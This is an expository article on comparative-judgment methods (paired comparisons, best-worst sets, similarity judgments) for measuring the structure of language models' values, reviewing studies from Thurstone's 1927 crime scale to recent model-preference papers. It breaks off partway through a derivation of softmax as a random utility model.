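# Measuring the structure of an AI model's values with comparative judgments

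## What a comparison can tell us about values

Comparative judgment is a family of measurement methods in which a respondent compares items instead of grading each one alone. A typical question is which of two harms is worse. A researcher can use many such answers to build a scale, which gives every harm a number, or a map, which puts similar harms close together. Psychologists have used these methods on people for about a century. AI researchers now use them on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out which outcomes a model's answers favour, by how much, and on what grounds.

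### Thurstone's offences

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, applied a technique that psychologists had developed for sensations to moral opinion. He paired each of 19 offences, from vagrancy and libel to kidnapping and homicide, with every other, making 171 pairs. At the University of Chicago, 266 students underlined the more serious offence in each pair. This was a forced choice, so students who found two offences equally serious still had to underline one, "even if you have to make a sort of guess".

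The size of the majority can be used to measure how far apart two offences are in seriousness. Suppose 90 per cent of students call A worse than B, and only 55 per cent call B worse than C. Then A and B are further apart than B and C. Thurstone converted each percentage into a distance (a later section gives the mathematics) and so reduced 171 percentages to 19 numbers. To check these numbers, he used them to recalculate the percentages. His figures for seduction and forgery implied that 83 per cent of students would call seduction worse, and 82 per cent had. For other pairs, the calculated percentage was off by 6 or 7 points, and for a few by 8 or 9.

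Vagrancy ranked lowest on the scale and rape highest, and all four sex offences on the list ranked above every property offence. Rape ranked above homicide even though 56 per cent of students called homicide worse when they compared the two directly, because the scale also uses comparisons of each with the other 17 offences. Thurstone thought the discrepancy might be noise. He may well have been right, since a 56 per cent split among 266 people is only about two standard errors from even.

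It is less clear whose values this scale described. Some 70 years later Stone (2000), in *Thurstone's Crime Scale Re-Visited*, gave the same 171 pairs to 260 students and got scale values that correlated 0.51 with the old ones. Stone calls the similarity remarkable, which seems generous, since one set of values accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Only bootlegging, a live issue under Prohibition, fell clearly outside the general pattern. Pooling the respondents is a bigger worry, because a scale can fit a group very well without describing anyone in it. Thurstone himself called the pooling a weak point in his argument. Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, had 80 people judge all pairs of ten offences and found that a Thurstone scale fitted the averages very well. But the individual answers showed that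 most of the averaged data mixed distinct subgroups of people, who sorted the offences into sets that they could not compare with one another.

### The same question, put to a language model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a version of Thurstone's experiment on 23 language models. They used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a Thurstone-type scale to the results. Thurstone's percentages came from disagreement between students, whereas these come from a single model, whose answer to the same question can change each time it is asked.

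Thurstone measured seriousness as his students judged it, and left open whether they judged correctly. With similar caution, we can treat a language model's "values" as a pattern in its answers that predicts its further choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) adopt this reading in a footnote to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They say the model behaves *as if* preference orderings generated its answers, without implying anything about the mechanism. On this reading, we can speak of a model's preferences without assuming that it experiences anything or has motives of its own.

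Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave more coherent answers, with cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples for the largest. They go further and conclude that value systems emerge in these models "in a meaningful sense". Coherence alone can't establish that, because the "as if" reading also requires coherent answers. The conclusion would also require evidence from inside the network or from behaviour. Chawla and colleagues questioned seven open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and found that a mixture of several orderings often predicted a model's choices better than a single ordering did. A single scale fitted to one model may therefore be an average too, which is Borg's problem in a new form.

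### Why compare instead of rate

Rating *n* items takes only *n* questions, whereas comparing every pair takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2. In one experiment in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), ratings needed 2,400 calls to the model and comparisons needed 32,000. Researchers accept the extra calls because language models use number scales in idiosyncratic ways. In that experiment, ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 clustered between 5 and 7 unless the prompt discouraged this.

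Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows how much information can be lost by scoring replies separately. He had GPT-5 score chatbot replies from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 distinct values. On 7,000 pairs of replies, the separate scores tied 59.8 per cent of the time. When he showed GPT-5 both replies at once and allowed it to declare a tie, it did so for 3.9 per cent of pairs. Leaving ties aside, agreement with the reference labels rose from 75.2 to 81.1 per cent. GPT-5 could often tell apart replies that it had scored equally. On the 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels did not, it almost always chose a reply when asked to compare them, and it chose the right one in 78.5 per cent of cases.

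*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a paper at the language-technology conference EMNLP, is the most thorough test of the two formats, and its results are more mixed. The researchers used three collections of political texts that people had already compared in pairs: survey answers expressing fear of immigration, negative campaign advertisements, and grandstanding speeches in US congressional hearings. They computed a reference scale for each collection from the human comparisons, then had five open-weight models either score each text from 1 to 9 or compare texts in pairs.

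The bare scores were poor, and comparisons gave better measurements. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Different models concentrated their scores on different numbers, and on the immigration texts, agreement between one pair of models was 0.08, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Licht and colleagues suspect that models favour certain numbers because of their training, and they note that "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent" in one large body of training text.

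But bare scores are not the best one can do with a rating. Before a model answers, it assigns a probability to each possible next word or number, and a researcher can average over those probabilities instead of taking the top answer:

score = Σ *s* · P(*s*) / Σ P(*s*), summed over the scale points *s* = 1, …, 9.

If a model puts 60 per cent on 8, 30 per cent on 7 and 10 per cent on 6 (invented numbers), the score is 7.5 where the bare answer would be 8. With this correction, and five worked examples in the prompt, ratings matched or beat comparisons at putting texts in the right order. The figures for Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the larger models, are typical:

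| Texts | Rank correlation, comparisons | Rank correlation, averaged ratings | Error, comparisons | Error, averaged ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Negative advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Grandstanding | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

Rank correlation measures whether the order is right, and the error (on a scale from 0 to 1) measures whether the distances are right. Averaged ratings have the higher rank correlation in all three rows, while comparisons have the lower error in two. The gap in rank correlation can be much wider for a weak model. Llama 3.1 8B, given no worked examples, reached only 0.46 on the advertisements by comparing and 0.82 by averaged ratings. Comparisons did prove useful for finetuning (further training on human answers). A small model trained on 2,000 human comparisons per collection matched or exceeded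 the rank correlation of nearly all the prompted ratings.

Finetuning does not carry over to measuring values, because a model trained on human answers learns the human standard, and the aim is to measure the model's own. Averaged ratings do carry over where the probabilities are available, but companies that sell access to closed models reveal few or none of them. When Licht and colleagues tried GPT-4o, the probability of at least one scale point was missing for more than 90 per cent of texts. The accuracy figures carry over least of all, because they measure agreement with people, and no human reference scale is the right answer to what a model prefers. Even for political texts, the human scale was questionable. On 60 pairs where it contradicted a model's ratings, a majority of four fresh annotators, two of them co-authors of the study, sided with the model 41 times and with the human scale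 once.

The case for measuring a model's values with comparisons therefore rests mostly on heaping and ties in its ratings, and it is stronger for some models than others. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), switching from ratings to comparisons brought GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash between zero and about four percentage points closer to human ratings of news items.

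Comparisons also have faults. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) tested models on numerical facts about pairs of entities, and the models often picked the wrong entity even when their own estimates of the two numbers would have given the right one. Quick comparison questions seem to encourage shortcuts, and for values there are no known facts that would expose them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that forced choice also records a firm judgment and an arbitrary pick between two weighty considerations as the same answer. Asking repeatedly recovers some of this distinction, since an undecided respondent should split near 50–50, but a respondent who finds the matter trivial will split the same way.

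### One number, several considerations

All the questions so far ask for a preference judgment about which item is better, worse or more important (or, with the political texts, which has more of some quality). A similarity judgment instead asks which items are more alike, regardless of which is better. The psychologist Clyde Coombs made this distinction part of his 1964 theory of data, and course notes from the Personality Project illustrate it with two curves. The first shows the chance of a "yes" when the question is whether A exceeds B, which rises steadily as A increases relative to B. The second shows the chance of a "yes" when the question is whether A and B are close, which is highest when they are equal and falls as they differ in either direction.

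Preference judgments yield a scale, which places every item on a single line. A dimension is a property along which the items vary, such as how much harm an act does, and an item's place on the scale can depend on several dimensions. For example, Warr (1989), in *What Is the Perceived Seriousness of Crimes?*, used a survey of Dallas residents to ask whether people who call a crime serious mean that it is wrong or that it does damage. O'Connell and Whelan (1996), in *Taking wrongs seriously*, used a survey of Dubliners and found some evidence that people mean both, in proportions that cannot be determined from a single seriousness score.

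This is the central difficulty in measuring values by comparison. A small example with invented numbers shows its full extent. Model P's answers depend only on how harmful an act is. Model Q's answers depend on the average of harm and wrongfulness, and Q also rates the harm of each act differently from P.

| Item | Harm, for P | Harm, for Q | Wrongfulness, for Q | Scale value, for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
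| A factory poisons a stream | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| A friend reads a private diary | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A tired driver dents a parked car | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the scale values determine how often each item wins, P and Q will answer every preference question the same way, so more preference comparisons among these items won't distinguish them. A similarity question will, such as whether the poisoned stream is more like the diary or the dented car. For P, the diary is nearer to the stream (a distance of 2, against 4 for the car). For Q, the car is nearer (a straight-line distance of 5.8 across its two dimensions, against 6.3 for the diary).

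Similarity judgments have the opposite limitation. They show which considerations are present but not how much each one matters. Suppose Q still registered wrongfulness but stopped giving it any weight in its preferences. Its map of the three items would not change, but its scale values would become 8, 2 and 3, and the diary would drop below the dented car.

The number may reflect considerations other than the ones the question asked about. *Value Entanglement* (2026) used a set of sentences in which people's moral ratings were almost unrelated to economic value (a correlation of 0.05). In the models' answers, the correlation between the two was 0.46 for GPT-5.4 nano and 0.73 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The models were giving ratings, but comparisons of the same sentences would probably mix moral and economic value in the same way.

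Three kinds of extra information can close the gap. Similarity judgments supply candidate dimensions, which a researcher can compare with the preference scale. Differences between respondents help when several people or models share a map but have different positions on it. In *The perceived seriousness of crimes*, Borg, Hermann and Bilsky (2022) found such a case in three German city surveys, where one two-dimensional map accounted for differences between individual ratings that a single averaged scale would have hidden. Designed variation means writing items that differ in one chosen attribute, such as the number of people hurt, and estimating that attribute's weight from the change in preferences. This is the most direct of the three, but Borg and colleagues warn that a scenario that spells out an attribute may lead respondents to weigh something they would otherwise have ignored.

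## Choosing what to compare and in what format

A comparison can show whether a consideration affects a model's judgments only if the items differ on it and the question makes it relevant. The choice of items and wording therefore limits what a study can find, however good the statistical analysis is.

### Named values, outcomes and dilemmas

The simplest items to compare are the names of values. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguished ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), researchers apply his theory to language models more than any other, often through rating questionnaires. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put 242 rating items to 106 models, in about 31.8 million queries. Comparing the names directly takes far fewer queries, since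 ten values make only 45 pairs. *Online Assessment of Value Preferences by Paired Comparisons* (2008) asked people about all 45.

Asking a model to choose between named values makes it easy to compare the model with human surveys. But its choices mostly show how it ranks words. A model that has learned to speak well of benevolence can rank it first without giving up anything for it. Using a list of named values also fixes the dimensions in advance, which is awkward if the aim is to discover them.

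Concrete outcomes partly avoid both problems. Mazeika and colleagues included "You receive a kayak", a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. Outcomes come in amounts, so a researcher can ask how much of one outweighs another, and the answers may depend on something nobody thought to name. But any two outcomes differ in many ways at once, which makes the answers harder to interpret.

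Dilemmas put two values in conflict within a story. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) turned models' choices in dilemmas into win rates for the 45 pairs of Schwartz's values. This method requires labelling each option with the value it stands for. A language model did the labelling in that study, and human evaluators who checked a sample agreed with its Schwartz labels 83.5 per cent of the time, so roughly one label in six is doubtful. The details of a story can also favour one side. *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, which ranks 3,302 values from choices of this kind, adds a term to its choice model to account for questions whose phrasing favours one value.

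Outcomes are the best place to start when looking for dimensions. Dilemmas are more useful later, for checking whether a weight estimated from outcomes still holds when two considerations conflict.

### Attributes that are missing or tied together

Suppose that a model judges harms by how many people they hurt (*x*₁) and how deliberate they are (*x*₂), with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Its preference between A and B then depends on

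*w*₁(*x*₁ᴬ − *x*₁ᴮ) + *w*₂(*x*₂ᴬ − *x*₂ᴮ).

If every harm on the list is an accident, the second bracket is zero in every pair, so the model's answers will be the same whether it gives intent great weight or none. Similarity judgments wouldn't reveal this either, because an attribute that all the items share can't make some pairs more alike than others.

Now suppose that the list does include deliberate harms, but that *x*₂ is always twice *x*₁. The expression becomes (*w*₁ + 2*w*₂)(*x*₁ᴬ − *x*₁ᴮ), so the weights affect the answers only through the sum *w*₁ + 2*w*₂. For example, weights of 5 and 0, 3 and 1, or 1 and 2 all predict the same choices, and more questions about the same items won't separate them. If the two attributes are correlated but not perfectly, their weights can be separated with enough data. In an ordinary regression, a researcher needs about five times as much data to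 estimate the weights of two attributes with a correlation of 0.9 as precisely as if they were unrelated.

Lists written without a plan tend to contain such ties. Of the 20 sample outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues print, 12 happen to "you", mostly gifts, jobs and small pieces of work. The other eight are mostly national or global events. If a model ranked the global events highest, the reason could be that they affect more people or that they benefit someone other than the model. Finding out which would require a list that also includes small benefits to strangers (such as a stranger receiving a kayak) and large benefits to "you".

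Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built an experiment around such a tie in *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed nine models up to 40 choices by an imaginary user who always preferred, for example, a formal tool that avoided harm to an informal one that was just. The user could have been choosing for harm avoidance or for formality. They then swapped the styles and asked which option the user would pick. The models picked the option that matched the user's earlier value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so they mostly assumed that the user cared about style. This measures how models predict someone else's choices, so it is no evidence about what they value themselves. But the same design can be used to test a model's own values, and the result is a reason not to let a language model decide which of two tied attributes explains a set of answers.

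One can also vary a single attribute in steps. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. One of these "value ladders" is about a human feeling happy for ten minutes, and ranges from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of that person's life. Human reviewers sent back 35 ladders because they varied several things at once or merely changed an adjective.

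The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.5, check 146 ladders. For a ladder to pass, GPT-5.5 had to choose the higher rung in at least 95 per cent of comparisons within it and put all seven shuffled rungs in exactly the intended order. It also argued for and against the claim that each of the six steps between rungs increased only the chosen property, and a ladder failed if at least four steps looked clearly suspect. One hundred ladders passed all three checks. The last check was lenient, so some confounding probably remains. The top rung of the happiness ladder, for instance, adds laughter and tears.

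### Items with known answers

If a model's answers look incoherent, the model may have no stable preference, or it may be handling the question badly. Control items help tell these apart. Ladders can serve as controls because almost everyone would agree on the order of their steps. MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, the web summary of the ladder study, reports that models on average chose the intended step in 97.3 per cent of comparisons within a ladder. So the models could at least read the options and answer in the required form.

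Ladders still involve a value judgment, so a model that fails on one might disagree with the expected order. Factual controls avoid this problem because they have correct answers. A study of harms could ask, in the same layout and at the same length, which of two historical disasters killed more people. A study of similarity could ask which of three cities is furthest from the other two, and check whether the answers reproduce the real map. Twenty paired questions are enough to detect guessing, since a model that guesses gets 15 or more right only about 2 per cent of the time.

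Asking the model for each fact separately is also useful. If the model knows the facts and still picks the wrong item, as in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, the comparison format is at fault, and the value questions probably have the same problem.

Researchers who hire people to label text already use control questions. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, labelled 5 per cent of their items themselves and discarded all the answers of any worker who scored below 70 per cent on them. When the respondent is the language model under study, the researcher can't replace it, so if it fails the controls, the researcher has to change the format or give up on interpreting the answers.

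### What the question asks

"Which is worse?" asks for a judgment, which a model can give by reporting common opinion. "Which would you prefer?" asks the model to compare states of the world, and "Which would you do?" asks it to choose an action and makes it responsible for the result. A model might, without contradiction, call two deaths worse than one but still decline to kill one person to save two.

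Models may also refuse to answer questions about action. *Do LLMs Have Stable Preferences* asked models to choose between tasks. In one version, a model answered freely and could decline both tasks, and a second model identified its choice. In another version, the software accepted only one of the listed options. Forcing a choice yielded more comparisons among unpopular tasks but risked distorting the answers. If the tasks are harmful, forced choice also excludes refusal, which may be the most informative answer.

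"Which news would please you?" is different again, because news matters only to the extent that it is unexpected. Let *p* be the probability that a respondent already gives to an event, and *D* how much better the world is with the event than without it. Before hearing the news, the respondent has already counted on a share *p* of that benefit. Hearing it therefore adds only

(1 − *p*) × *D*.

Asking which event is better news can give a different answer from asking which event the respondent would choose. In an example with invented numbers, the two events are "somewhere in the world, a patient recovers from a terminal illness" (*p* = 0.999, *D* = 1,000) and "you receive $30" (*p* = 0.01, *D* = 2). Here *p* is the probability the respondent already gives the event, and *D* is how much more they value it happening than not happening. The value of learning that an event happened is (1 − *p*)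 × *D*, which is 1 for the recovery and 1.98 for the money, so the respondent would prefer the news about the money. If they had to choose which event would happen, they would choose the recovery, because its *D* is higher.

This is a serious problem for Mazeika and colleagues' wording. They told models that the options "describe observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state they would prefer. Read literally, that is the news question. But they interpret some of the answers as trades and conclude that GPT-4o would give up roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. The answers support that conclusion only if GPT-4o understood that saving one group meant losing the other. If it didn't, the ratio also reflects how surprising each rescue would be and what each rescue would suggest about the rest of the world.

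A researcher who wants to measure trades can remove much of the ambiguity by stating both consequences in each option. For example, one option could be that these ten people recover and that one dies, and the other that the ten die and the one recovers. Mazeika and colleagues tested other phrasings, such as "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?", and GPT-4o's utilities correlated highly across them, which suggests that small changes of wording matter little overall. But neither question makes clear that the options exclude each other, and on a list with items as different as kayaks and asteroids, the overall correlation can stay high while the ratio between two particular items changes a lot.

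### What one answer implies

An answer to a pair question gives one inequality between utilities, *u*(A) > *u*(B).

One answer to a best-worst set gives several pairwise comparisons. If a respondent picks A as the best of A, B, C and D, and D as the worst, then A beats B, C and D, and B and C beat D. That settles five of the six pairs, all except B against C. In general, one answer on *n* items settles 2*n* − 3 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is all three pairs for three items and seven of ten for five.

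These implied results are weaker evidence than answers to the same number of separate questions. Four items allow only 12 different best-worst answers, whereas five separate pair questions allow 32 combinations. Treating the five results as independent observations will therefore overstate the precision of the scale. The implied results from one set also can't form a cycle, so researchers looking for cycles should ask about pairs directly. Using the implied results also assumes that B would still beat D if A and C were not there, which needs testing.

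Similarity questions give inequalities between similarities, written here as *s*. If the answer to "Is A more like B or C?" is B, then *s*(A,B) > *s*(A,C). In an odd-one-out triplet, picking C implies two inequalities:

*s*(A,B) > *s*(A,C) and *s*(A,B) > *s*(B,C).

It doesn't show whether C is closer to A or to B. Asking the other kind of question three times, with each item in turn as the reference, would rank all three similarities, as long as the answers were consistent.

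Odd-one-out questions suit a search for unnamed dimensions because they let the respondent choose the basis of comparison, but that basis may have nothing to do with values. Given a poisoned stream, a flooded cellar and a stolen bicycle, a model may well pick the bicycle because the other two involve water. The researcher can ask which item differs most "in what makes it bad", or choose items so that topic and moral character aren't correlated. Choosing items this way is safer because the extra phrase may influence what the model attends to.

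### Which questions to ask

A hundred items make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triplets. Each triplet yields three questions of the form "Is A more like B or C?", for a total of 485,100. Repeating each question multiplies these numbers. Ajayi and colleagues compared each of the seven steps of 100 ladders with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times per pair, which took about 420,000 calls.

Researchers therefore ask only some of the possible questions. Louviere, Lings and colleagues (2013), in *An Introduction to the Application of (Case 1) Best-Worst Scaling*, recommend a balanced incomplete block design, in which every set has the same size, every item appears equally often, and every pair of items appears together equally often. They arranged six holiday destinations in ten sets of three, so that each destination appeared five times and each pair appeared together twice.

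With 100 items in sets of four, each item appears with three others per set, so it must be in 33 sets to appear with each of the other 99 exactly once. That takes 100 × 33 / 4 = 825 sets. The answers settle 4,125 of the 4,950 pairs, with a sixth as many questions as asking about each pair separately.

One reason for balance is that people may guess a survey is about whatever keeps appearing in it. A language model that gets each question in a new conversation can't notice which items recur. Balance still matters for simple scores, because an item that happens to be compared with strongly preferred items will get a misleadingly low score.

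Random sets are easier to make, and fewer are enough to estimate a scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad cite a rule of thumb of 1.5 to 2 sets of four per item, or 150 to 200 sets for 100 items. They also found that, for the same total number of answers, it made little difference whether they collected more sets or more answers per set. But 200 sets include at most 1,200 of the 4,950 possible pairs. The other comparisons have to be inferred from the scale, which works only if a single scale is the right description of the model's values.

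Adaptive selection uses earlier answers to choose the next question. For example, Mazeika and colleagues favoured pairs with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. Repeating a comparison with an obvious answer would teach them little, but adaptive selection can also make noise look like structure.

Choosing comparisons based on earlier results can make random judgments look reliable. Suppose we start with 32 items, pair those with equal records in each round, and decide every comparison by coin flip. After five rounds, one item has won every time and another has lost every time. From the second round on, the winner has beaten only opponents that had won all their earlier comparisons, so a choice model places it even higher than it would after five wins over random opponents. Cambridge Assessment's *Investigating the reliability of adaptive comparative judgment* simulated this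 effect for a method that schools use to grade essays. A standard reliability statistic, on which 1 is perfect, could exceed 0.8 even when the data were random. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that one company made its software less adaptive because of such concerns, and that the largest platform for these assessments stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

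Adaptive selection of pairs can bias tests of a language model's consistency in either direction. It can inflate the spread of the scale, which makes the answers look more reliable. It also concentrates on close pairs, where reversals and cycles are most likely, so it can make the model look less consistent than a random sample would. Mazeika and colleagues' procedure has an optional last step that uses the choice model's own confident predictions in place of answers for pairs the language model was never asked about. A test that included those pairs would partly compare the choice model with itself. The remedy is to draw a random sample of pairs, including some complete triples, before adaptive selection begins, and to use it only for testing.

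### Scoring best-worst answers

Best-worst answers need very little arithmetic. An item's score is

(times best − times worst) / times shown,

which runs from −1 to 1. An item that appears in 33 sets and is best in 15 and worst in 6 (invented numbers) scores 9/33, or 0.27.

This simple count has a close link to the multinomial logit model, the standard choice model for more than two options. In that model, the probability that a respondent picks item *i* as the best of a set is exp(*u*ᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(*u*) over all the items in the set. A version for best-worst answers, called maxdiff, makes the probability of picking *i* as best and *j* as worst

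P(*i* best, *j* worst) = exp(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*u*ₖ − *u*ₗ),

where the sum covers every possible choice of a best item *k* and a different worst item *l*. To fit the utilities, one multiplies these probabilities over all the sets and looks for the utilities that make the product largest. In the logarithm of the product, the respondent's answers appear only in the term

Σ *u*ᵢ × (times *i* was best − times *i* was worst).

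If the statistical model is right, the differences between the counts contain all the information the answers give about the utilities. Louviere and colleagues conclude that researchers can often skip the regression. But if a language model switches between several orderings, as Chawla and colleagues found, the counts average over them and lose the evidence of switching, so it is best to keep the raw answers.

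Counts also do a poor job of separating items in the middle of the scale. A consistent respondent may never pick a middling item as best or worst, and all such items then score zero. Louviere and colleagues found this even with six destinations, where one person's third and fourth choices tied. Language models can be more consistent than people, especially at settings that remove randomness from their answers, so ties could be common. Smaller sets reduce ties, as does a second question about the items left over. In a set of four, a question comparing the remaining two completes the ranking.

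### The evidence for best-worst sets

Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowdworkers judge how positive 3,207 English words and short phrases were, either by rating them on a nine-point scale or by picking the most and least positive from sets of four (best-worst scaling). They then split each method's answers into random halves and correlated the scores from the two halves. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings, and best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30 per cent as many answers. Each best-worst answer involves two picks, though, so it may take more effort than a rating. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. These figures are the most relevant to descriptions of outcomes, which are more complicated than single words.

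Reliable answers may still measure the wrong thing. Louviere and colleagues compared 420 Sydney residents' scores for the six destinations with the trips they reported taking in the past year. The scores accounted for 86 per cent of the variation in average trips, which is encouraging but based on only six data points.

The closest precedent for measuring values is *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, by Lee, Soutar and Louviere. They randomly assigned members of an online panel in Western Australia to Schwartz's rating survey (202 people) or to a best-worst version (404 people). The best-worst version showed 11 sets of values and asked for the most and least important "guiding principle" in each. The paper describes sets of six, with each value appearing six times and alongside each other value three times. This design requires 11 items, but the paper mentions ten. Lee,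 Soutar and Louviere may have split universalism into two items, since their sample question has an item that is only about nature.

The ratings bunched together, with universalism, security, self-direction and conformity all averaging 4.36 on a scale from −1 to 7, while their best-worst scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.18. Both methods put benevolence first and power last. Schwartz's theory arranges the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The order that Lee and colleagues recovered from best-worst answers correlated 0.99 with the theoretical order, against 0.73 for the ratings. The best-worst format itself creates some of the conflict, because a person who raises one value must lower another, but that alone would not put the values in the order the theory predicts.

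Best-worst scores have a less clear advantage in the comparison with behaviour. Lee and colleagues correlated each value with 20 self-reported behaviours and counted the significant correlations with behaviours that belonged to other values. There were 86 for the raw ratings and 28 for the best-worst scores, but adjusting the ratings for each person's average reduced their count to 20. Much of the advantage therefore came from removing differences in how people use a scale, which simple statistics can also do. The whole questionnaire took 12 minutes less on average with the best-worst version. Lee, Sneddon and colleagues (2019) later extended the method to 19 values in *Testing and extending Schwartz refined value theory using a best-worst scaling approach*. Their three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 people, supported the refined theory.

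No published study appears to use best-worst sets to measure a language model's own values. Models can answer in this format. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) had several of them pick the best and worst of four historical texts. One human annotator's agreement on the full best-worst answer was 0.46 with DeepSeek-V3 and 0.40 with another human, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But those models were judging a property of the texts rather than their own preferences. It is unclear whether best-worst sets measure a model's preferences better than pairs do. The human evidence doesn't settle this, because models don't tire and may have trouble with longer lists of options. A pilot could ask about the same 20 or 30 items in both formats and compare the resulting scales.

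A study of dimensions needs at least one preference format and one similarity format, and the choice within each depends on the question:

| Format | What one answer implies | Questions for 100 items | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | One item ranks above another | 4,950 for every pair | Are the preferences consistent, or do they contain cycles? |
| Best-worst set of four | Five of six pairs | 825 in a balanced design, 150–200 at random | Where do many items stand on a single scale? |
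| "Is A more like B or C?" | One inequality between similarities | 485,100 for every question | Which items are closest to a chosen one? |
| Odd-one-out triplet | Two inequalities between similarities | 161,700 for every triplet | What considerations group the items when the question names none? |

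## Asking a language model and reading its answers

A model's choice between two items can depend on their order, their labels and the wording of the question, as well as on the items themselves. Researchers therefore ask about each pair many times, varying the order, labels and wording.

### From a prompt to a win count

Suppose the pair is a factory poisoning a stream and a friend reading a private diary. The researcher writes a prompt that asks which is worse, gives each act a label, and allows only a label as the answer. Other versions of the prompt swap the order of the acts, change the labels, or reword the question without changing its meaning. The model answers each version several times. A program reads each reply, looks up which act the label stood for, and gives that act one win. If poisoning the stream wins 31 of 40 readable replies, its win rate is 78 per cent.

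Chawla and colleagues followed this procedure with 50 items per task, which makes 1,225 pairs. They wrote four prompts for each task, using two wordings, each with and without a role for the model to play. Each prompt presented the pair in both orders, so every pair had eight versions, and they sampled each version repeatedly. Their program counted a reply only if it named one of the two labels, and for models that reason in writing first, it read only the final answer. Telling a model that it is a professional comedian may change which joke it picks for reasons unrelated to its default taste, so a study of values should probably leave roles out.

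The labels on the items can bias a model's answer, just as their order can. If the first item is always labelled A, swapping the items can't separate a tendency to choose the first item from a tendency to choose the letter A. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites one study in which the letter mattered more than the position, and another in which 43 models still favoured "A" after the researchers randomised the order.

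Chawla and colleagues drew their labels at random from the alphabet, but their printed algorithm draws two letters only once per pair, so each item keeps its letter in both orders. A model that leans towards one of those letters would then favour the same item in both orders. This bias should average out over many pairs, but it could add to the inconsistency that the study measures, and the study's controls held only the prompt and the order fixed. Showing each item in both positions and under both letters is safer, and takes four versions of each comparison.

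### Reading probabilities or counting samples

A language model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) come from scores called logits, through a formula called softmax:

P(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ),

where *u*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, the sum covers the whole vocabulary, and τ is a setting called temperature. A researcher can read the probabilities of the two labels directly, or let the model answer many times and count.

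In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios that differed in expected return and risk. For the seven open-weight models, they read the logits, which give the exact probabilities for a prompt in a single call. For the closed models, they mostly estimated the probabilities from repeated answers. Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that were neither portfolio's label, so anyone reading probabilities needs to check that the model is answering the question.

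Sampling answers is less precise than reading the model's probabilities directly. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the standard error is about 16 percentage points with ten samples, the number Mazeika and colleagues usually took per prompt, and 8 points with 40. Samples also can't distinguish a probability of 99.9 per cent from one of 99.999. But sampling is often the only option for closed models, and it suits models that reason before answering. Such a model's reasoning has usually settled the choice before it gives its final letter. Most of the variation therefore comes from differences between one piece of reasoning and the next, so the researcher has to sample the reasoning as well as the answer.

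### Softmax as a random utility model

In a random utility model, each option's utility has a random part, and the respondent picks the option with the highest draw. Softmax is exactly equivalent to a model of this kind. Let the utility of label *i* be

*U*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + τεᵢ,

where the εᵢ are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution. The chance that such a draw is below *x* is exp(−e^(−*x*)). Label *i* wins if, for every other label *j*,

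εⱼ < εᵢ + (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)/τ.

Fix εᵢ at *x*. The chance that all the other draws are low enough is the product of their separate chances. Multiplying this product by the Gumbel density at *x*, which is e^(−*x*) exp(−e^(−*x*)), gives

e^(−*x*) exp(−*S*e^(−*x*)), with *S* = Σ exp((*u*ⱼ − *u*ᵢ)/τ),

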